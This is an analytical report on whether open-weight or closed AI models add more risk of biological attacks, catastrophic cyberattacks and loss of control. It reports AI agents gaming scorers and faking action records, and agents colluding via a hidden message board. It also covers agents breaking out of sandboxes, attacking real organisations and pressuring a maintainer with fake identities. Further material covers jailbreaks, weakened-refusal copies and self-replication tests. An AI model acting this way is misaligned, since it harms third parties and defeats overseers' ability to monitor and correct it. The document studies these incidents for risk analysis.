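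That would give companies even more say over who may do which research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are already making value judgements for society without democratic oversight (WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't compile a list like Anthropic's for downloaded copies of their models, because they never see the messages. The lack of such cases therefore isn't evidence that people misuse open-weight models less. In one of Anthropic's cases outside biology, a researcher in China who was building military targeting software used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network, and Anthropic had no logs of what the other model did.

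Investigators can still learn about misuse in other ways, such as from seized computers, informants or interviews. University of Cambridge research revealed in July 2026 that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for help designing explosive devices, The Irish Times reported. But such discoveries depend on chance and may come only after an attack.

### How many people would try?

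People who agree about what the models can do may still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how many attackers exist. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of a research organisation on long-term risks, says the first question is why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

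In the same article, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that AI will supply the missing expertise. He thinks there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September that he anticipated a potential "societal-scale bioweapon incident" within a year. Neither man estimated the number of likely attackers.

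The risk of a successful attack depends heavily on the number of serious attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Ten attempts would give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give about 95%. AI could make each attempt more likely to succeed, and could also increase the number of attempts by persuading more people that one is worth making.

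Open-weight models seem to add more risk if Amodei is right about how many of these people there are, because a single shared copy without refusals could help all of them, while each would have to get past a closed model's safeguards separately. If the main danger is instead a few well-trained groups or state programmes, the difference shrinks, because they can disguise their requests to closed models as well as run open-weight ones.

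Zhang's thesis proposes that developers state their assumptions about attackers before testing a model, including the attackers' skills, money, organisation and time. A test with undergraduates might greatly understate the help a trained virologist could get. It could also overstate the danger if almost no undergraduate would attempt an attack.

### Would a small attack come first?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks society would get a warning before a catastrophic biological attack, because AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most are very bad at it today, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. An early AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments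 to panic then and ban open weights. He would rather save political effort for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI takeover.

Alexander considers the strongest objection to his argument to be that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while AI goes from helping attackers a little to helping them enormously. As an invented example, if serious attempts happen on average once every two years, there is about a 61% chance that any given year passes without one. A year is longer than most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments in any case.

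His argument also depends on the first successful attack being small. That is plausible for anthrax, which he counts among the agents that don't scale, but a single attack with a contagious pathogen could cause a very large outbreak. The argument also requires investigators to recognise AI's part in the early attack, which is harder when the attacker used a model offline.

Even a quick ban on new open-weight releases would leave attackers with the models already released, which people could keep improving. The ban might be enough if the warning came while those models offered only slight uplift, but if the warning came late, the ban would do little about the models that had caused the alarm.

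Governments have taken some precautions against an attack. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations. Controls on DNA orders can stop an attacker whichever model they used, but only if the attacker has to buy from a supplier that follows the rules.

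## Which kind of model adds more to the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks?

A model can do far more of the work in a cyberattack than in a biological attack, which needs a laboratory. Open-weight models probably add more to the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks than closed models do, because the best of them can now build working attacks and nobody can cut off their users. But closed models are still much better at long attacks, and the best-documented espionage campaign run by an AI used a closed model.

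### What would make an attack catastrophic

No cyberattack has yet reached even OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, so an attack would have to do at least twenty times as much damage to reach the monetary threshold.

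A cyberattack could become catastrophic by spreading through software that thousands of organisations share, or by stopping an essential service for longer than emergency arrangements can cover. A hospital can work from paper for a few days, but a region without electricity for a month would run short of clean water and medicine. Few attackers want that much damage, because criminals who lock up a company's files for ransom need a victim who can still pay, and a government that attacked another country's power grid would risk a war. A catastrophic attack is more likely to come from a government already at war, an extremist group, or criminals whose program spreads further than they intended.

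Epoch AI explains that an attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. AI has made both steps faster. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning.

Models can also continue an attack once they are inside a network. In AISI's simulated attack on a company, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder later reported six of ten for a newer version. But the simulated company had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Most public tests also stop well short of a catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could damage a particular power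 station so badly that its engineers couldn't restart it, or do this at many sites before anyone reacted.

### Attack tests of the best open-weight models

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most alarming study of an open-weight model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. The model's success rate on ExploitBench was close enough to Mythos Preview's that the difference could easily be due to chance. Kumari reported that on a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

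GLM-5.3 also worked well with human help. Over a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees. These researchers were professionals who knew what to ask for, so an amateur might have achieved much less.

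Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body with no model to sell, also found a large improvement. It gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each of the 41 known browser flaws in ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight, Claude Opus 4.8 on one, and GLM-5.2 on none, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

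Closed models did better in Irregular's tests of whole attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios, which drew on real incidents and required it to choose a route, move between machines and recover from failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that the tests were not identical. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. No open-weight model had finished any of Irregular's scenarios until Kimi K3 did in August. Irregular's business is AI security, so reports of dangerous models are good publicity for it, but the gap between the closed and open-weight models is too large for that to explain.

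Another security company, A Security of Israel, got the opposite ranking in November. It ran its attack-testing system on each of seven models, against web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models, also averaged 86%. Each test site had 14 flaws, so V4.1 Flash led the other two by only one flaw, 13 to 12.

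The open-weight model V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. A full scan would cost more, because these figures cover only part of the system. A Security, which ran the test, would benefit from a cheap model for its product. It also tested no Anthropic model, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models beat the best closed ones.

### Why the rankings change with the task

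| Task | Tester, and what it sells | Open-weight result | Closed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known browser flaws | Anthropic: closed models | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| The same kind of flaws, one attempt at each | Japan's AI Safety Institute: nothing | GLM-5.3: top level on 8 of 41 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1 of 41 |
| Attacks with many stages | Irregular: AI security | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test |
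| Planted flaws in web applications | A Security: automated attack testing | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
| One common type of access flaw | Semgrep: tools that check code | Kimi K3: 24.4% found | Claude Opus 5: 58.8% found |

The last two tests both cover common software flaws, but their results support opposite conclusions. A Security's system gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate, so the models didn't have to work out where to look. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* measured what share of the real flaws in a dataset each model found. GLM-5.3 found only 13.9%, about the same as Opus 4.8, but about 82% of the flaws it reported were real. Semgrep cautions that scores on this task vary a lot between runs.

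A good support system can therefore make up for a weakness in the model. Attackers can build such systems too, and they don't need the best model if a cheaper one does each small step well enough. Errors matter more in long attacks, because a mistake at one stage can ruin every later stage. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the older GLM-5.2 also did better on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research.

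Test settings can change a score even more than the choice of model. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored an average of 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The institute then found that the model had not submitted its work for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed how the test passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the score rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞 reports a score of 5.22 for Opus 4.8, but the institute took that figure from its earlier tests and didn't rerun Opus 4.8 with new settings. GLM-5.3's lead may be partly a result of the changes the institute made for it.

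The institute also warned that a high score doesn't prove a model can break into real browsers. It tested the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the flaws were already public, so the model might have remembered their solutions. A failed test doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks the ability either, because attackers can give it whatever tools and information they like.

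### Misuse that people have observed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing legitimate tests. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points. Claude also reported false successes, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims.

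The campaign stole information and didn't shut anything down, but a saboteur would have to break in the same way. The campaign is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's later comparison of safeguards. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple tricks got GLM-5.3 to help with malicious requests in 64 to 100% of simulated tests and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards since the campaign, but a test with a few known tricks can't rule out that a patient group would find another.

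Documented attacks with open-weight models are rarer and smaller. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that got its commands from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who hijacked a cloud account and ran an open-weight model there.

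Criminals are interested in using open-weight models. Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). A ransomware analyst in the same article said criminals could use the model instead of buying stolen access to closed models. Baker added that much of the AI-written malicious code researchers had found so far wasn't very good. The forum discussions provide very little evidence of how many attacks succeeded.

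### Why the record favours open-weight models

As with biology, the longer list of incidents involving closed models is weak evidence that they cause more harm. Anthropic had records of how Claude was used in the espionage campaign, but no developer has such records for downloaded copies of its models.

Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 300 use open-weight ones, and investigators discover 20% of the first group but only 1% of the second. The public would hear of 20 cases with closed models and 3 with open-weight ones, even though three times as many attackers used open-weight models. These numbers are invented, and more attackers may actually have used closed models while those were clearly better. We can't tell from the published cases which kind attackers used more.

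The bias is weaker for some uses of open-weight models than for others. The malicious software in Ukraine contacted Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, which left something for investigators to trace. Companies that rent out open-weight models could keep records of what their customers do. The record of closed-model misuse is also incomplete, because developers choose which cases to publish and can't report attackers they didn't notice.

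A less biased count would have to start from the victims. Investigators could take a random sample of break-ins and look for signs of AI in the malicious code or on captured servers. Even then they would often struggle to tell which model wrote a piece of code, and skilled attackers could remove the traces.

### Which attackers gain the most

As in biology, open-weight models probably add the least risk from well-funded states, because these states can disguise their use of closed models. In 2025 a state-backed group chose Claude even though it could have downloaded an open-weight model and avoided exposure. That choice makes sense if Claude was better by enough to justify the risk. As open-weight models catch up, such groups have more reason to run them privately instead.

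Mid-level criminal groups and extremists stand to gain more. They may have enough skill to run a model but too few experts to develop exploits themselves, and a ban from a closed service can disrupt their work. Anthropic found that developers had posted versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days of its launch. Most of these groups would commit more theft and extortion, which is costly but far from catastrophic. The catastrophic risk comes from the few that want destruction or lose control of what they release.

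### How both kinds help defenders

Hugging Face turned to open-weight models after the July 2026 break-in because the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable stopped its staff from analysing the intruders' code, CBS News reported. Defenders can't wait for a company to review an appeal during an incident. Vetting them in advance could prevent some of these failures. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

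Early access to the strongest closed models has greatly helped a selected group of organisations. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Many other organisations benefit too, because a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital doesn't benefit if no participant checks the software it uses.

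Those defenders can use open-weight models. Z.ai says that 1,097 of the flaws it found with GLM-5.3 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). If this unverified claim is right, a model that anyone can download found flaws that people had overlooked for decades. Defenders can also run the model on their own machines, without sending confidential code to another company.

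Reliability matters more to defenders than to attackers, who may not care if a model strays onto another machine. Defenders of a hospital, for example, can't let a model interfere with equipment that keeps patients alive. In A Security's tests, V4.1 Flash reported flaws outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. Help Net Security reported that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule against using code from memory.

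### When repairs outpace attacks

Defenders have the advantage when they find a flaw first and can get the fix to users quickly. A browser maker can search its code with a strong model before each release, fix what it finds and update most users automatically. An attacker who later gets an equally good model will then find fewer flaws. This works only if the search is thorough. GLM-5.3 found all the planted flaws in A Security's tests only when the company combined three runs, so defenders should search repeatedly and, where they can, with several models.

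Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can then build an exploit to use against people who haven't installed the patch. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. AI shortens the time needed to build such exploits. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash turned public flaws into an exploit in eight hours.

Suppose a program on 100,000 machines has a flaw, and the developer has just released an update that fixes it. Each week, the owners of half the remaining unpatched machines install the update. If attackers need four weeks to build an exploit, they will find about 6,000 machines still vulnerable. If they need one day, they will find about 91,000. The possible damage is about fifteen times as large, even though the owners install the update at the same rate.

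Defenders can recover some of this time by prioritizing repairs better. The Japanese institute suggests checking whether models can already exploit a flaw, in addition to the usual checks of how severe it is and whether attackers are using it. A company would then check whether it runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute hasn't tested whether this approach improves decisions, and it warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

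Even perfect priorities don't protect equipment that its owners can't update in time. A power company, for instance, may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can update a control computer. An outage in these systems could also do the most harm. The developer of a closed model can block attempts to use it against a known weakness for as long as the developer monitors its use, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 can still be used against the same machine years later.

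## Where would loss of control be most likely to start?

On present evidence, loss of control would most likely start inside a laboratory that builds closed models, because the strongest systems run there first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the versions released to customers. An open-weight model that escaped control would probably be less capable, but it would be harder to stop because nobody can switch off every copy.

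### Why the danger may begin inside a laboratory

Before customers get a new model, the laboratory tests it and uses it for its own research, often running far more copies than an outsider could afford. For one set of tests in July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a command line. Agents inside a laboratory may also be close to its computing clusters, training code and model weights.

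Mistakes there can spread to later models. If a model with the wrong goals helps to build its successor, it could pass those goals on or weaken the tests that would have revealed them. As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice such mistakes.

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI's share of the research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but the amount of code doesn't show who had the ideas.

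In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Developers of open-weight models also use their models internally. A Kimi model is as private as Claude until Moonshot publishes its weights. The same argument therefore applies to Moonshot, but its models reach each level of capability some months later.

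### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. An agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect its public products.

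The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. But they could all install software from a shared internal service, and one agent began leaving messages there by creating folders whose names the others could read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

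Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, so they organised large projects to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

This search for clues about the scorer led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and combined them with previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

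Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in anyway, while a few refused on ethical grounds. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. The fakes they found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people, but the same method could hide an agent's actions from a human investigator.

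OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, and it later quarantined the research model's weights.

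OpenAI could have acted much earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. In early July, security staff rebuilt the shared service after the agents overloaded it, but they didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

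Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove private information from their report. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents in those transcripts would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### The breaches at Anthropic and AISI

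OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each of the six, the model was supposed to attack a fictional target and had been told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Anthropic had also run the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers.

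The three models involved behaved differently when they reached real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data. It eventually recognised that the systems were real in all four of its runs, but didn't stop for that reason in any of them.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's own security software removed the package after about an hour. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
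- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

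In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI ended all the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for such conduct, which fulfils a request in a way that nobody wanted.

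### Kimi K3 leaves its sandbox

A milder incident in August involved Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The American research firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox based on AISI's software. The sandbox blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones, Business Standard reported. The model found this gap and used it to copy the test's reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not attack anyone, and it stopped once it had the answers.

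Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called this "specification gaming", meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. He also argued, in The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, that Kimi K3 lacks the guardrails of the American models. But in the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the testers had switched off many of the closed models' safeguards, so these incidents don't show that Kimi K3 is more likely to break rules than a closed model under the same conditions.

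### Does poor containment explain the incidents?

Some critics blame the testers more than the models. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, argue that OpenAI's training rewarded undetected cheating, and that impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox then made the problem worse. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and point out that every high-profile incident happened in a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

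The incidents differed in ways that matter to this argument:

| Tests | How agents reached the internet | Could they do the task as intended? | Did any continue after recognising a real target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploited flaws in a shared service | Often not | Yes |
| Anthropic | Testers left it open by mistake | Had trouble reaching the target in two of the three cases | Yes, Opus 4.7 |
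| AISI | Testers opened it deliberately | Yes, but faulty prompts suggested otherwise in some runs | Not yet clear |
| Frontier Security | Testers left outgoing connections open | Yes | Attacked no outside system |

OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support the critics. When the company gave its models the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100.

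An October experiment also showed how much the instructions matter. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents then probed Epoch AI's website for administrators' credentials and other private information. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and reconnected. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

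Careless testing doesn't explain everything, though. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and agents that are better at hacking will find more. Training can also cause problems that a stronger sandbox wouldn't fix. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thinks training the model to resist planted instructions may have caused this.

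An agent can be dangerous without having goals of its own. If it shuts down a power grid to get a better test score, the people who lose electricity are harmed as much as if it had intended to hurt them.

If the critics are right about containment, open-weight models are a concern too. Only a few laboratories run closed frontier models, and they have been tightening their controls. Thousands of organisations could run an equally capable open-weight model, and some would give it an impossible task, an internet connection and no monitoring. Accidents might therefore be more frequent, but smaller, because few of these organisations could run as many copies as OpenAI did.

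People also disagree about whether these incidents already count as loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says they do, because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which there must be no clear way to regain control. The incidents don't meet that definition, because OpenAI and AISI could still shut their agents down.

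Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. In September, Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers (International Business Times UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). To do that, the agents would have to keep running on machines nobody had given them, which is also the main worry about open weights.

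### Copies that nobody can shut down

OpenAI could shut down its agents in July because they ran on its own computers. When a model's weights are published, a cloud company can close an account that runs a dangerous copy, and the police can seize a server, but nobody can find and shut down every copy.

People who retrain an open-weight model might also make it dangerous by accident. Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They also warn that many products may depend on the same few base models. If one of those models had learnt to behave well only when monitored, many products could fail in the same way at once.

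Retraining an open-weight model won't usually make it stronger than the models the laboratories have. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that people who download a model can use it but can't improve it without a laboratory's resources. They are therefore more likely to release a less restrained copy of an existing system than to create the first of a new and more dangerous kind.

Open weights also make it easier for a model to copy itself, because an agent based on an open-weight model can download its own weights. A closed model normally can't reach its weights, so someone would have to steal them, or the model would have to break into wherever the laboratory keeps them.

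### How well can models copy themselves?

Palisade Research tested this skill in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Each agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application and steal login credentials. It then had to install a set of weights, along with the software and instructions needed to run them as a new agent.

| Model doing the hacking | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
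|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | Its own | 6 to 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen | 81% |

The skill had improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded only about 5% of the time, according to The Decoder. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents from a single prompt, without human help.

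The closed models copied Qwen because they couldn't reach their own weights. This shows how the two kinds of model could be more dangerous together. A closed agent could do the difficult hacking and leave behind copies of an open-weight model that no developer could monitor or switch off. If the closed model's developer then banned the account that started the attack, the ban wouldn't affect the copies.

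The test measured whether models could replicate, not whether they would do so unasked. The researchers told the models to copy themselves, gave them tools, and pointed them at systems they had deliberately made vulnerable (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). The results don't show whether a copy could survive for months while administrators tried to remove it. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found significant obstacles to lasting replication in both closed and open-weight models, including trouble retaining context. AISI's RepliBench tests many of the component skills but not the whole process.

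The number of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. If a copy tries to copy itself n times before then and each attempt succeeds with probability p, n × p must be greater than 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate in the test, four attempts would be enough. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against ordinary computers, a copy would need more than 1,000 attempts.

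A copy also needs suitable hardware. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single specialised Nvidia card, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro needs around eight. A server that large would be much harder to hijack unnoticed, because there are fewer of them and their owners pay a lot to use them. For now, the open-weight models that could spread most easily are much less capable than the best ones, and probably worse at avoiding removal.

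### Would closed systems give six months' warning?

Alexander thinks open weights pose only a limited takeover threat. He estimates the closed frontier is about six months ahead. If the closed systems are aligned when a dangerous open-weight model arrives, he argues, they will have had six months to warn people and prepare a response. He expects the defenders to have the advantage even after that. He also says nobody currently knows how to align AI, so open-weight users would not be disrupting a situation that the big companies had already made safe.

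If closed systems aren't aligned, the first dangerous system will probably be a closed one. If they are aligned, they can help protect everyone from the open-weight models that follow. Either way, an open-weight model would be unlikely to start a successful takeover.

In a third case, the laboratories keep unaligned models under control. OpenAI's response to the July incident includes more alignment training, but also closer monitoring, stronger sandboxes and clearer rules about who can stop a run. If these controls work, a laboratory could safely use a model that would misbehave without supervision. An open-weight model that later reached the same level of capability could have the same faults and no supervision. The laboratories also wouldn't trust their own models enough to rely on them for defence. Given the present state of alignment research, this case seems at least as likely as the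 one in which closed models are aligned.

Alexander's six months could also shrink. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first message from one agent to another and the alert that led to the shutdown. That is more than a third of six months, even though OpenAI had full access to the agents' reasoning. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. A model that deliberately hid its intentions would take longer to catch than agents that discussed their plans on a message board.

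AISI estimates the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, so the warning could be shorter than six months from the start. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of its July agents. Counting from July, AISI's estimate would put that between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer if OpenAI's internal model was well ahead of the public ones.

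Even a shorter warning would be useful, for example to cloud companies learning to spot hijacked machines. But the argument is much stronger if alignment has succeeded than if people are still struggling to keep closed models inside their sandboxes.

### Does the lack of evidence justify leaving loss of control out?

Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their guidelines for lack of substantial evidence that open release worsens it, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. But the guidelines list misalignment as a possible source of harm and adopt red lines for loss of control from their companion framework. A developer following them would have to suspend the release of a model that crossed one of these red lines, but the guidelines don't analyze how publishing the weights changes the danger.

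The public record is consistent with their claim. The incidents in which agents broke into real organisations involved closed models, while Kimi K3 only cheated on a test. The Decoder reports that by summer 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

But accidents with downloaded copies, like misuse of them, are less likely to come to light. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. A small company whose open-weight agent misbehaves, by contrast, may never notice or may keep quiet about it. Open-weight models have also been capable of long attacks only since the summer, so there has been little time for serious accidents. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to leave the risk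 out.

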